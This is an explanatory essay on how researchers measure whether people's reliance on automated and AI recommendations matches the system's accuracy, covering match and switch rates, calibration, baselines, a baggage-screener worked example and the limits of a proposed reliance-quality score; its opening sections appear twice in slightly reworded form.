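# Do Users Match Their Reliance on Automated Recommendations to the System's Accuracy?

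## What a match rate is and what calibrated reliance would mean

Computer systems recommend decisions in lending, hiring, medicine, criminal justice and many other fields, and a person usually accepts or rejects each recommendation. All of these systems make mistakes, some far more often than others, so it matters how people treat the recommendations. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, studied this problem with autopilots, alarms and industrial controllers, and researchers on human-AI interaction later took it up. One question is whether the share of a person's decisions that agree with the recommendation, which is easy to record, rises and falls with the system's accuracy. Another is whether people notice a difference in accuracy when nobody has told them about it.

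Suppose an airport baggage screener works at two desks on alternate days. At each desk, an aid beside the X-ray monitor labels every bag "threat" or "clear", and the screener then searches the bag or lets it go. The two aids look identical, but one labels 90% of bags correctly and the other 60%. Nobody has told the screener which is which. A search shows what was in the bag, so the screener gets outcome feedback (the correct answer after the decision) on searched bags but not on those let through.

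### The terms

The aid's reliability, or accuracy, is the share of its recommendations that are correct, here 90% and 60%. The screener's unaided accuracy is the share of bags the screener would judge correctly without the aid. Decision correctness is the share of final decisions the screener gets right with the aid.

The match rate is the share of final decisions that agree with the recommendation, whatever the reason. If the label reads "threat" and the screener searches the bag, that is a match, even if the screener had already spotted a knife and never glanced at the label. Papers use several names for this rate. *Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) calls it the agreement fraction, and *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) calls it "adherence". Some agreement would occur even if the screener never saw the label, so researchers need that baseline match rate before they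 can infer influence from the observed one.

The switch rate is narrower. It is the share of initial disagreements with the system in which the person changed to the system's answer.

Both rates are meant to measure reliance, the behaviour of letting a recommendation determine or change one's decision, but they do so imperfectly. A match may be coincidence, and a switch rate leaves out every case where the system merely confirmed what the person already thought.

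The literature defines over-reliance and under-reliance in two ways, which can lead to different conclusions. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of how researchers measure them, defines over-reliance as accepting an incorrect recommendation and under-reliance as rejecting a correct one. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2023) instead compares totals, so a person over-relies when their match rate exceeds the system's accuracy and under-relies when it falls short. At the weaker desk, 60 recommendations in 100 are right, so a screener who follows 75 must have followed at least 15 wrong ones, and a screener who follows 50 must have rejected at least 10 right ones. A screener who follows exactly 60 may still have followed some wrong ones and rejected as many right ones.

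### Trust, and where the question came from

Trust is different from reliance. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, define trust as an attitude, roughly the expectation that a person or machine will help someone reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and they stand to lose. In their account, beliefs about the machine shape the attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to behaviour if circumstances allow, which they often don't. An operator may trust a machine but lack the time to engage it, or find that engaging it takes more effort than it saves. People may also rely on a machine they don't trust. A screener whose supervisor demands a search after every "threat" label will match the aid on every alarm even while thinking it useless. Schoeffer and colleagues hold that trust is neither necessary nor sufficient for reliance. A questionnaire about trust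 therefore cannot replace a record of decisions.

The worry that people rely on machines wrongly predates the current wave of AI, and human-factors researchers still use the terms Parasuraman and Riley set out for it in 1997. "Use" is the operator's voluntary switching on or off of automation. "Misuse" is over-reliance, which shows up as lapses in monitoring or as biased decisions. "Disuse" is neglect of automation that could have helped, much of which they blamed on false alarms. "Abuse" is the automation of a function by designers and managers who don't consider how it affects the people left in charge of it. Parasuraman and Riley also thought it hard to predict whether a particular operator would use a particular system, because trust, workload and perceived risk interact and individuals differ a lot.

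Lee and See opened their review seven years later with examples of both failures. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* let it drift off course for 24 hours after its automated navigation malfunctioned, and it ran aground. Some paper mill operators rejected automated controllers and lost whatever benefit the controllers offered. As a remedy, Lee and See proposed trust that corresponds to what the machine can do, and they called this correspondence calibration. They drew it as a graph with the machine's capability along one axis and the person's trust along the other. Calibrated trust lies on the diagonal, with overtrust above it and distrust below.

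It is hard to put numbers on that graph because trust and accuracy have no common unit. Nobody can say which point on a five-point trust scale corresponds to an aid that is right 90% of the time. A match rate is a percentage, like accuracy, so it could be used for the trust axis. The diagonal can then be read as a rule that users should follow a 90% accurate aid 90% of the time, but there are good reasons to doubt that this would be sensible.

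### Two things "calibrated" can mean

If the airport asks whether its screeners' reliance is calibrated, it could be asking whether they rely less on the worse aid overall. This is sensitivity to reliability, which is how much a person's reliance changes when the system's overall accuracy changes. The airport could also be asking whether screeners reject the particular recommendations that are wrong. This is case-level discrimination, which is how much more often a person follows correct recommendations than wrong ones.

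Lee and See's own terms can accommodate both. "Resolution" is how finely trust distinguishes levels of capability, so a person who trusts a poor machine almost as much as an excellent one has low resolution. "Specificity" is the degree to which trust attaches to particular functions of a machine, or to its state at a particular moment, rather than to the machine in general. High specificity comes closest to the case-level question, though it describes an attitude and that question is about behaviour.

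A person can do well on one of these and badly on the other. Two hypothetical screeners, Marta and Joel, each handle 100 bags at each desk. Marta has an accurate idea of how reliable the two aids are, and follows 90 recommendations at the better desk and 60 at the weaker one. But she is bad at reading X-ray images, so her choice of which labels to reject is effectively random. Joel doesn't know that the desks differ and follows 75 recommendations at each, but he reads the images well, and most of the labels he overrules are wrong.

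| Screener | Aid's accuracy | Match rate | Correct labels followed | Wrong labels followed | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marta | 90% | 90% | 81 of 90 | 9 of 10 | 82 of 100 |
| Marta | 60% | 60% | 36 of 60 | 24 of 40 | 52 of 100 |
| Joel | 90% | 75% | 75 of 90 | 0 of 10 | 85 of 100 |
| Joel | 60% | 75% | 60 of 60 | 15 of 40 | 85 of 100 |

Marta's match rates track the aids' accuracy exactly, but she follows wrong labels just as readily as right ones. She would have done better to follow every recommendation, which would have given her 90 correct decisions with one aid and 60 with the other. Joel's match rate is the same at both desks. He rejects 15 good recommendations at the better desk, but he still makes more correct decisions than Marta at both. A supervisor who saw only the match rates would commend Marta and send Joel for retraining.

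Research on AI advice mostly defines "appropriate reliance" case by case, as following the advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* accordingly sorts decisions into correct adherence (following correct advice), detrimental adherence (following wrong advice), corrective override (rejecting wrong advice) and detrimental override (rejecting correct advice). When there are only two options and the advice is fixed, as at the baggage desk, scoring people on correct adherence and corrective override amounts to scoring their final decisions, so the measure doesn't separate how a person used the advice from how well the decisions turned out.

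Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, raise a different objection to the case-level definition. In many experiments, people with an AI system do better than people alone but worse than the AI alone, which suggests that they should have followed it more often. Yet when researchers sort the errors case by case, most of the loss comes from accepting bad advice, which is usually called over-reliance. The same participants therefore appear to rely on the AI both too little and too much. Guo and colleagues attribute this contradiction to the definition's failure to separate two mistakes. A person may misjudge how often the system is right, or may know this and still misjudge whether to follow it in a particular case. Telling people the system's measured accuracy might correct the first mistake, whereas the second might need better incentives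 or a better display.

Their alternative separates the two. They define the reliance level as the probability that a person follows the AI when its answer differs from their own. They then compare the person's results with those of an ideal decision-maker who has the same information, and divide the shortfall into a part due to following the AI too often or too rarely and a part due to following it in the wrong cases, which they call discrimination loss. By this measure, most of Marta's shortfall is discrimination loss. The approach also weights mistakes by how much they lower the chance of a correct answer. Wrongly choosing between the person's answer and the AI's matters little if both were about equally likely to be right, but a simple count of over-reliant decisions doesn't reflect this.

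This also requires knowing what each person would have answered without the AI. Whether the researcher knows that depends on how the experiment was set up.

### Two ways to run the experiment

In the concurrent design, the person sees the case and the recommendation together and makes one decision. In the sequential design, the person answers alone, sees the recommendation, then gives a final answer. Psychologists call the sequential design the judge-advisor system. In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), a typical example, participants read a profile of someone, make a yes-or-no prediction and rate their confidence, see the AI's prediction with an explanation, then predict and rate their confidence again. A study by He and colleagues used a similar procedure with 249 participants and logic puzzles. Each participant read a short text, chose one of four answers, and could change it after seeing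 the AI's answer. The AI was right on four of every six puzzles.

A concurrent experiment yields a match rate and, if the researcher knows the right answers, decision correctness and case-level discrimination. It yields no switch rate, because participants give no first answer to switch from. For the same reason, researchers can't determine whether the advice changed any single decision. A separate group that works without the aid can provide a baseline for the average but not for the individual. Schoeffer and colleagues chose the design for its realism, since in many real decisions people make no independent judgement before they see the system's output. However, some participants may never form a view of their own. Guo and colleagues have to rule this out, because their definition of reliance assumes that people make their own prediction and also consult the AI's.

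The sequential design provides all of the concurrent measures as well as the switch rate. He and colleagues report both the agreement fraction and the switch fraction, but restrict their measures of appropriate reliance to cases of initial disagreement because they argue that initial agreement does not clearly show reliance. This is reasonable, but it excludes cases in which the AI endorsed a person's own mistake. It can also leave a small sample. One analysis in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) used 206 disagreements from 27 participants and found that people who were more confident in their first answer were less likely to give it up (odds ratio 0.58), after controlling for whether the AI and the person were right. A low switch rate may therefore result from self-confidence as much as from any opinion about the system.

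Stating an answer first may also change the behaviour under study. Schoeffer and colleagues point out that people can anchor on what they have already said.

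## What a match rate is and what calibrated reliance would mean

Computer systems recommend decisions to people in lending, hiring, medicine, criminal justice and many other fields. Usually the system proposes an answer and a person accepts or rejects it. All of these systems make mistakes, some far more often than others, so it matters how people treat the recommendations. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, studied this problem with autopilots, alarms and industrial controllers, and researchers on human-AI interaction later took it up. The share of a person's decisions that agree with the recommendation is easy to record. Does that share rise and fall with the system's accuracy, and do people notice a difference in accuracy when nobody has told them about it?

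Suppose an airport baggage screener works at two desks on alternate days. At each desk, an aid beside the X-ray monitor labels every bag "threat" or "clear", and the screener then searches the bag or lets it go. The two aids look identical, but one labels 90% of bags correctly and the other 60%, and nobody has told the screener which is which. Because a search shows what was in the bag, the screener gets outcome feedback only on searched bags, where outcome feedback means learning the correct answer after the decision.

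### The terms

The aid's reliability, or accuracy, is the share of its recommendations that are correct, here 90% and 60%. The screener's unaided accuracy is the share of bags they would judge correctly without the aid. Decision correctness is the share of the screener's final decisions that are correct when the aid is on.

The match rate is the share of final decisions that agree with the recommendation, whatever the reason for the agreement. If the system labels a bag "threat" and the screener searches it, that counts as a match even if the screener had already spotted a knife and never looked at the label. *Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) calls this quantity the agreement fraction, and *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) calls it "adherence". Some decisions would match even if the screener never saw the label, so researchers need to know that baseline match rate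 before they can infer influence from the observed one.

The switch rate is narrower. It is the share of initial disagreements with the system in which the person then changed to the system's answer.

The match rate and the switch rate both imperfectly measure reliance, which is letting a recommendation determine or change one's decision. A person may match the recommendation by coincidence, and the switch rate leaves out every case where the system confirmed what the person already thought.

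The literature defines over-reliance and under-reliance in two ways, which can disagree. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance, defines them case by case, so that accepting an incorrect recommendation is over-reliance and rejecting a correct one is under-reliance. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2023) compares totals, so that a person over-relies when the match rate is above the system's accuracy and under-relies when it is below. At the weaker desk, 60 recommendations in 100 are right, so a screener who follows 75 must have followed at least 15 wrong ones, and a screener who follows 50 must have rejected at least 10 right ones. A screener who follows exactly 60 may still have followed some wrong ones and rejected as many right ones.

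### Trust, and where the question came from

Trust is different from reliance. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, define trust as an attitude, roughly the expectation that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person stands to lose. In their account, beliefs about the machine shape this attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to behaviour if circumstances allow. Circumstances often prevent it. An operator may trust a machine but lack the time to engage it, or find that engaging it takes more effort than it saves. People can also rely on a machine they don't trust. A screener whose supervisor demands a search after every "threat" label will match the aid on every alarm, even while thinking it useless. Schoeffer and colleagues hold that trust is neither necessary nor sufficient for reliance. A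 questionnaire about trust therefore cannot replace a record of decisions.

The worry that people rely on machines wrongly is older than the current wave of AI. In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley defined four terms that are still used to discuss it. "Use" is the operator's voluntary switching on or off of automation. "Misuse" is over-reliance, which shows up as lapses in monitoring or as biased decisions. "Disuse" is neglect of automation that could have helped, and they blamed much of it on false alarms. "Abuse" is the automation of a function by designers and managers who don't consider the effect on the people left in charge of it. Parasuraman and Riley also thought it hard to predict whether a given operator would use a given system, because trust, workload and perceived risk interact and individuals differ a lot.

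Lee and See opened their review seven years later with examples of both failures. The cruise ship *Royal Majesty* ran aground after its automated navigation malfunctioned and the crew let it drift off course for 24 hours. Some paper mill operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit. As a remedy, Lee and See proposed trust that corresponds to what the machine can do, and they called this correspondence calibration. They graphed the person's trust against the machine's capability. Calibrated trust lies on the diagonal, with overtrust above it and distrust below.

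It is hard to put numbers on that graph because trust and accuracy have no common unit. Nobody can say which point on a five-point trust scale corresponds to an aid that is right 90% of the time. A match rate is a percentage, like accuracy, which makes it an easy substitute for trust on the graph. The diagonal would then imply that users should follow a 90% accurate aid 90% of the time, and there are good reasons to doubt that they should.

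### Two things "calibrated" can mean

If the airport asks whether its screeners' reliance is calibrated, it could be asking whether they rely less on the worse aid overall. This is sensitivity to reliability, which is how much a person's reliance changes when the system's overall accuracy changes. The airport could also be asking whether screeners reject the particular recommendations that are wrong. This is case-level discrimination, which is how much more often a person follows correct recommendations than wrong ones.

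Lee and See's terms can cover both. "Resolution" describes how finely trust distinguishes levels of capability, so a person who trusts a poor machine almost as much as an excellent one has low resolution. "Specificity" describes whether trust attaches to particular functions of a machine, or to its state at a particular moment, rather than to the machine in general. High specificity comes closest to the case-level question, but it describes an attitude, and the case-level question is about behaviour.

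A person can do well on one of these and badly on the other. Two hypothetical screeners, Marta and Joel, each handle 100 bags at each desk. Marta has an accurate idea of how reliable the two aids are, and she follows 90 recommendations at the better desk and 60 at the weaker one. But she is bad at reading X-ray images, so her choice of which labels to reject is no better than chance. Joel doesn't know that the desks differ and follows 75 recommendations at each, but he reads the images well, and most of the labels he overrules are wrong.

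| Screener | Aid's accuracy | Match rate | Correct labels followed | Wrong labels followed | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marta | 90% | 90% | 81 of 90 | 9 of 10 | 82 of 100 |
| Marta | 60% | 60% | 36 of 60 | 24 of 40 | 52 of 100 |
| Joel | 90% | 75% | 75 of 90 | 0 of 10 | 85 of 100 |
| Joel | 60% | 75% | 60 of 60 | 15 of 40 | 85 of 100 |

Marta's match rates track the aids' accuracy exactly, but she follows wrong labels as readily as right ones. She would have made more correct decisions, 90 and 60, by following every recommendation. Joel's match rate is the same at both desks. Although he rejects 15 correct recommendations at the better desk, he makes more correct decisions than Marta at both, yet a supervisor who saw only the match rates would commend her and send him for retraining.

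Research on AI advice typically defines "appropriate reliance" case by case, as following the advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* splits decisions into the four cells this definition implies: correct adherence (following correct advice), detrimental adherence (following wrong advice), corrective override (rejecting wrong advice) and detrimental override (rejecting correct advice). With a two-way choice and fixed advice, as at the baggage desk, scoring people on correct adherence and corrective overrides is the same as scoring their final decisions, so the measure no longer separates how a person used the advice from how well the decisions came out.

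Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, object to the case-level definition for a different reason. When people with an AI system do better than people alone but worse than the AI alone, the result suggests that they should have followed the AI more often. Yet when researchers sort the errors case by case, they find that most of the loss comes from accepting bad advice, which is usually called over-reliance. So the same participants appear to rely on the AI both too little and too much. Guo and colleagues attribute the contradiction to two different mistakes that the definition does not separate. A person may be wrong about how often the system is right, or may know this but misjudge whether to follow it in a particular case. Telling people the system's measured accuracy might fix the first mistake, while the second might need better incentives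 or a better display.

Their alternative separates the two. They define the reliance level as the probability that a person goes with the AI when its answer differs from the person's own. They then compare the person's results with those of an ideal decision-maker who has the same information, and divide the shortfall into a part due to following the AI too often or too rarely and a part due to following it on the wrong cases, which they call discrimination loss. The approach also weights mistakes by their consequences. Choosing the wrong answer matters little if the person and the AI were about equally likely to be right, and a plain count of over-reliant decisions doesn't reflect that. The approach requires a good deal of extra information, because the researcher has to know what each person would have answered without the AI, and many experiments don't collect this.

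### Two ways to run the experiment

In the concurrent design, the person sees the case and the recommendation together and makes one decision. In the sequential design, also called the judge-advisor system, the person answers alone, sees the recommendation, then gives a final answer. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) uses a typical sequential design. Participants read a profile of someone, predict one of two outcomes and rate their confidence. They then see the AI's prediction with an explanation, and predict and rate their confidence again. A study by He and colleagues used a similar procedure with logic puzzles. Its 249 participants read a short text for each puzzle, chose one of four answers, and could change their choice after seeing the AI's. The AI was right on four of every six puzzles.

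A concurrent experiment yields a match rate and, if the researcher knows the right answers, decision correctness and case-level discrimination. It can't yield a switch rate, because participants don't give an answer before seeing the advice. For the same reason, researchers can't determine whether the advice affected any single decision. A separate group that works without the aid can provide a baseline for the average, but not for an individual. The design's advantage is realism. Schoeffer and colleagues chose it partly because many real decisions involve no independent human judgement before the system's output appears. But some participants may never form a view of their own. Guo and colleagues have to assume that they do, because their definition of reliance presupposes that people make their own prediction and also consult the AI's.

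The sequential design provides all the measures that the concurrent design does, plus the switch rate. He and colleagues report both the match rate and the switch rate, but restrict their measures of appropriate reliance to cases of initial disagreement because, they argue, the other cases do not clearly show reliance. That is a fair reason, but the restriction excludes cases in which the AI endorsed a person's own mistake. It can also leave a small sample. One analysis in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) rests on 206 disagreements from 27 participants. In that analysis, people who were surer of their first answer were less likely to give it up (an odds ratio of 0.58), after adjusting for whether the AI and the person were right. A low switch rate may therefore come from self-confidence as much as from any opinion about the system.

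Stating an answer first may also change the behaviour under study, because people can anchor on what they have already said, as Schoeffer and colleagues point out. The sequential design probably causes a more serious problem for anyone who wants to generalise to ordinary work, because it measures over-reliance while using a technique known to reduce it. Buçinca and others, in earlier research described by He and colleagues, studied three "cognitive forcing functions", techniques meant to stop people from accepting AI advice without thought. One was to ask for a decision before showing the advice, and it worked better than simple explanations did. This matters because the sequential design dominates part of the field. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used it and 4 used the concurrent design (some used both).

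### Alarms and silence

The baggage aid gives two kinds of message, an alarm or no alarm, and people can treat them quite differently. Human-factors researchers call acting on an alarm compliance and not acting when there is no alarm reliance, a narrower sense of the word than in research on AI advice. The distinction came out of an experiment in Joachim Meyer's *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* (2001), in which people made less than optimal use of a warning system's information. Meyer's *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (2004) built a general analysis of warnings on it. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) explains that a compliant operator drops the current task to respond to an alarm, while a relying operator takes silence to mean that all is well. The two responses are partly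 independent, and different factors affect them. Both terms describe observable behaviour and imply nothing about trust, which *From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience* considers an advantage.

Some driving-simulator studies have found that false alarms reduce compliance, as one would expect, but the evidence is mixed. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* cites other simulator studies in which drivers complied about equally often at different false-alarm rates. In its own second experiment, participants ignored the cues whether the system's reliability was high or low.

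A single accuracy figure and a single match rate both hide this distinction. Suppose that 10 of every 100 bags at the weaker desk contain a threat, a far higher rate than any airport sees without planting test items. The aid flags 8 of the 10 threats and 38 of the 90 harmless bags, so it labels 60 of the 100 bags correctly. A screener who is tired of false alarms stops searching bags. The screener now agrees with the aid on all 54 "clear" labels and none of the 46 alarms. The resulting match rate of 54% is close enough to the aid's 60% accuracy to look like calibration. The screener makes the correct decision on 90 of the 100 bags but lets all 10 threats through.

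## How match rates relate to correct decisions

A match rate counts decisions to follow correct recommendations together with decisions to follow wrong ones. When a decision has only two options, as at the baggage desk, simple algebra can separate the two kinds if someone eventually finds out which recommendations were right.

### Recovering the two rates

Let r be the aid's accuracy, a the share of its correct recommendations that a person follows, and b the share of its wrong recommendations that the person follows. A fraction r of the recommendations are correct and the rest are wrong, so the match rate is

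m = r·a + (1 − r)·b

With two options, rejecting one means choosing the other. A person therefore reaches the right answer either by following a correct recommendation or by rejecting a wrong one, and the share of correct decisions is

c = r·a + (1 − r)·(1 − b)

Take a third hypothetical screener, Ruth, who handles 100 bags at each desk. At the desk with the 90% aid, 87 of her decisions match the label and 85 are correct. At the desk with the 60% aid, 70 match and 66 are correct. Adding the two equations removes b, and subtracting one from the other removes a, which gives

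a = (m + c − 1 + r) / 2r

b = (m − c + 1 − r) / 2(1 − r)

At the better desk, a is (0.87 + 0.85 − 0.10) / 1.8 = 0.90, and b is (0.02 + 0.10) / 0.2 = 0.60. So Ruth followed 81 of the 90 correct labels and 6 of the 10 wrong ones. At the weaker desk, a is 0.80 and b is 0.55, so she followed 48 of the 60 correct labels and 22 of the 40 wrong ones.

Schoeffer and colleagues have built a free tool that solves an equivalent set of equations. Its only inputs are the system's accuracy, the match rate and the share of correct decisions, so researchers can use it on older experiments that reported only totals.

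The estimate of b is sensitive to small changes in the data when the aid is good, because few of its recommendations are wrong. If Ruth had made 84 correct decisions at the better desk instead of 85, with the same number of matches, b would be 0.65 instead of 0.60. The same change at the weaker desk would move b by little more than 0.01.

The equations also show how decisions can improve without any improvement in judgement. If a person starts to follow all recommendations more often, right and wrong alike, so that a and b both rise by 10 points, correct decisions rise by 10 points times (2r − 1). That is 8 points with the 90% aid and 2 points with the 60% aid. Something like this may have happened in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, where adding explanations to the AI's advice raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. The explanations' effect on following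 the advice did not differ detectably between correct and wrong advice in either comparison (p = 0.404 and p = 0.387). The paper cautions against reading the gain as a better ability to tell correct advice from wrong advice.

### Matches that would happen anyway

Ruth's match rate is 17 points lower at the desk with the less accurate aid, but that doesn't necessarily mean she has noticed the difference between the aids. Her baseline match rate, which is how often she would agree with the aid if she never saw its labels, also depends on the aid's accuracy.

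Suppose Ruth judges 75% of bags correctly on her own (h = 0.75) and her mistakes have nothing to do with the aid's. Her answer agrees with the aid's when both are right. It also agrees when both are wrong, since there is only one wrong answer to give. The baseline match rate is therefore

h·r + (1 − h)·(1 − r)

This comes to 70% at the better desk and 55% at the weaker one. If she had ignored both aids, her match rate would still have fallen by 15 points between the desks, so 15 points of the 17-point drop are not evidence that she noticed anything.

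The better a person is at the task, the more closely this baseline follows the aid's accuracy. A screener who never made a mistake would agree with the two aids 90% and 60% of the time without seeing their labels, and would appear perfectly calibrated on a plot of match rate against accuracy. A screener who guessed would agree with each aid half the time.

The remaining 2 points understate how differently Ruth treats the two aids. The labels added 17 matches at the better desk and 15 at the weaker one, but without the labels she and the aid would have disagreed on only 30 bags at the better desk, against 45 at the weaker one. If she never abandons an answer that the aid agrees with, she switched in 17 of 30 disagreements (57%) at the better desk and 15 of 45 (33%) at the weaker one. If she had switched 57% of the time at the weaker desk too, her match rate there would have been about 80%,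 not 70%. Subtracting the baseline is necessary, but the remaining difference still doesn't measure how willing she was to defer.

All of this assumed that human and AI errors are independent, which is often unrealistic. A cluttered bag, for example, is hard for both a person and a machine. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence against independence from ten datasets that include medical images, online reviews and faked videos. When one person working without advice disagreed with the AI, a second unaided person was right 71% of the time if the AI was right but only 47% of the time if the AI was wrong. If human errors were unrelated to the AI's, we would expect the second person to be right at least as often when the AI was wrong, since the first person had answered correctly in those cases.

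Shared errors can change the baseline a great deal. Suppose Ruth's mistakes overlap with the aid's as much as possible. At the better desk, her 25 mistakes then include all 10 of the aid's, so the two disagree on the other 15 bags. At the weaker desk, the aid's 40 mistakes include all 25 of hers, so they again disagree on 15. The baseline is 85% at both desks, and Ruth's 70% at the weaker desk would mean that seeing the labels had made her agree with them less. If her mistakes and the aid's never fall on the same bag, the baseline falls 30 points, from 65% at the better desk to 35% at the weaker one. At each desk, Ruth's unaided accuracy and the aid's accuracy are the same in both cases, so those two numbers aren't enough to determine the baseline.

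The formula needs a further change when there are more than two options, because the user and the AI can then both be wrong without agreeing. With four options, as in the logic puzzles that He and colleagues used, two wrong answers would match only a third of the time if users and the AI spread their errors evenly over the wrong options.

### Measuring the baseline

Researchers can avoid these assumptions by having people decide the same cases without advice. Suresh, Lao and Liccardi (2020) did this with 175 adults in an online experiment reported in *Misplaced Trust*. In one task, participants told apart similar animals, such as leopards and jaguars. In the other, they judged which of two photographs showed more people. The recommendations came from real image-recognition models. Each participant answered 32 questions, eight of them without a recommendation, and the researchers randomly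 varied which kinds of animal and crowd those eight showed.

On the animal questions, participants who saw the recommendations agreed with them 84.4% of the time, while those who did not see them gave the same answer as the recommendation 50.7% of the time. For crowds, the figures were 77.5% and 50.4%. Seeing the recommendation raised agreement by about 34 points for animals and 27 for crowds. A reader could not infer this effect from the 84.4% alone, because people who were good at the task and ignored the model could have agreed with it just as often.

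The baseline was almost exactly 50% because Suresh and colleagues chose questions so that half of the recommendations were wrong. When r is one half, the baseline formula gives 50% whatever a person's own accuracy, as long as errors are independent. Errors were nearly independent here, since participants without advice got 59.4% of the animal questions right where the hidden recommendation was correct and 58.0% where it was wrong. The 50% figure doesn't carry over to other studies. With the same people and independent errors, a model that was right 80% of the time would have had a baseline of about 55% for animals and 63% for crowds.

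The extra agreement did not help the participants. The rates at which they followed correct and wrong recommendations imply that about 56% of their decisions were correct for animals and 63% for crowds, compared with 58.7% and 71.9% when they worked alone. This result, too, depends on the share of recommendations that were wrong. On test images, the models were right at least 72% of the time on every kind of question. If 80% of the recommendations had been right and participants had followed correct and wrong ones at the same rates as in the experiment, about 77% of their decisions on animals and 79% on crowds would have been correct, which is better than they did alone. So although the experiment is good evidence that recommendations influence people even when they are wrong, it is poor evidence that people would have been better off without these models.

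Short videos explaining the model and its prediction had a similar effect to the recommendations themselves. In the crowd task, requiring participants to watch the videos raised agreement by 8 points compared with showing the recommendation alone, but did not make them more accurate on questions where the recommendation was wrong.

### The range of possible outcomes

Even when a study doesn't record how many decisions were correct, the match rate and the system's accuracy limit how many could have been. Schoeffer and colleagues calculate these limits for decisions with two options. In their central example, an AI makes ten recommendations, of which seven are right, and a person follows seven. At best, the person follows the seven right ones and rejects the three wrong ones, so all ten decisions are correct. At worst, the person follows all three wrong ones and rejects three right ones, so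 only four decisions are correct. A 70% match rate with a 70% accurate system is therefore compatible with 40% to 100% of decisions being correct.

Their general result has three cases, but they reduce to one line:

|m + r − 1| ≤ c ≤ 1 − |m − r|

The highest possible share of correct decisions falls one percentage point below 100% for every point of difference between the match rate and the system's accuracy, so users can be right in every case only when the two rates are equal.

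Ruth's share of correct decisions could be anywhere from 77% to 97% at the better desk and from 30% to 90% at the weaker one, so her match rate at the weaker desk is little guide to how well she did there.

The upper limit also means that a person can beat the system only with a match rate above 2r − 1, which is 40% for a system that is right 70% of the time and 80% for one that is right 90% of the time. Joel, who followed 75 labels at the better desk, could not have reached 90 correct decisions there however well he read the images. The two kinds of error in the totals sense are therefore not symmetrical, because a person who follows too many recommendations can always still beat the system in principle, while one who follows too few cannot once the match rate falls to 2r − 1.

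A person who can't tell right recommendations from wrong ones follows both at the same rate, so a and b are both equal to m. The expected share of correct decisions is then

c = (1 − r) + (2r − 1)·m

In the 70%/70% example, 58% of decisions are correct. The person follows 70% of the correct recommendations (49% of all decisions) and rejects 30% of the wrong ones (another 9%). If the system is right more than half the time, such a person does best by following every recommendation, which only equals the system's accuracy.

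Anything above this line reflects some ability to pick out the wrong recommendations. The distance above it is 2r(1 − r)(a − b). Ruth is 5.4 points above the line at the better desk, where a − b is 0.30, and 12 points above it at the weaker desk, where a − b is 0.25. The distance is larger at the weaker desk because there are more wrong labels to catch.

In a small sample, a person can make more correct decisions than the system by luck. Schoeffer and colleagues calculate that someone who follows seven of ten recommendations at random, from a system that is right on seven, has an 18.3% chance of doing so. The chance is about 31% for someone who follows 95 of 100 recommendations at random from a system that is right on 60. That person rejects only five recommendations and outperforms the system if at least three of them are wrong.

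### A quality score and what is wrong with it

People with the same match rate can differ widely in how many decisions they get right, so Schoeffer and colleagues propose a score, Q, for how well a person relied on the system given how often they followed it. Q is 0 if the share of correct decisions is the lowest possible at that match rate and 1 if it is the highest possible. They present Q as unaffected by the system's accuracy, which would let researchers compare studies that used different systems.

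The system's accuracy affects Q: it appears in the formula because it determines the lowest and highest possible results. Ideally, someone who cannot tell correct recommendations from incorrect ones would get the same score in every case, and 0.5 would be the natural value. In the 70%/70% example, this person gets 58% right and the possible range is 40% to 100%, so Q is 18/60, or 0.3. The paper's hypothetical illustration shows such a person scoring 0.5, but only because that person follows exactly half of the recommendations.

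In fact Q reduces to three different ratios, depending on the match rate:

| Match rate | What Q equals | Q for a person who can't discriminate |
|---|---|---|
| At or below 1 − r | Share of followed recommendations that were right | r |
| Between 1 − r and r | Share of wrong recommendations that the person rejected | 1 − m |
| Above r | Share of rejected recommendations that were wrong | 1 − r |

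Ruth's scores illustrate the problem. At the better desk, her match rate is just below the aid's accuracy, so Q is the share of wrong labels she rejected (4 of 10, or 0.40). At the weaker desk, her match rate is above the aid's accuracy, so Q is the share of her rejections that were justified (18 of 30, or 0.60). Her quality of reliance appears 50% higher at the weaker desk, although she followed correct labels less often relative to wrong ones there.

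The problem affects one of the paper's own conclusions. Schoeffer and colleagues apply Q to a 2021 experiment by Liu, Lai and Tan, where the AI was right about 67% of the time and participants scored 0.29 with one type of explanation and 0.22 with another. They compare these scores with the 0.53 scored by participants without explanations in an experiment by Schoeffer and others, where the AI was right about 57% of the time. They suggest that task complexity or the participants' backgrounds might explain the gap. But people who could not tell correct recommendations from incorrect ones would have scored about 0.33 in the first experiment and 0.43 in the second. Participants scored slightly below that level in the first and above it in the second, so a difference remains, but it is considerably smaller than the difference in raw scores. Q is safer to use within one study, with the accuracy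 fixed and the match rates close together.

### Other measures

Researchers haven't settled on a replacement for the match rate, and the main candidates all have gaps. Raees and Papangelis sort the 22 studies in their review into three groups by how they conceive of appropriate reliance, with ten in each of the two larger groups.

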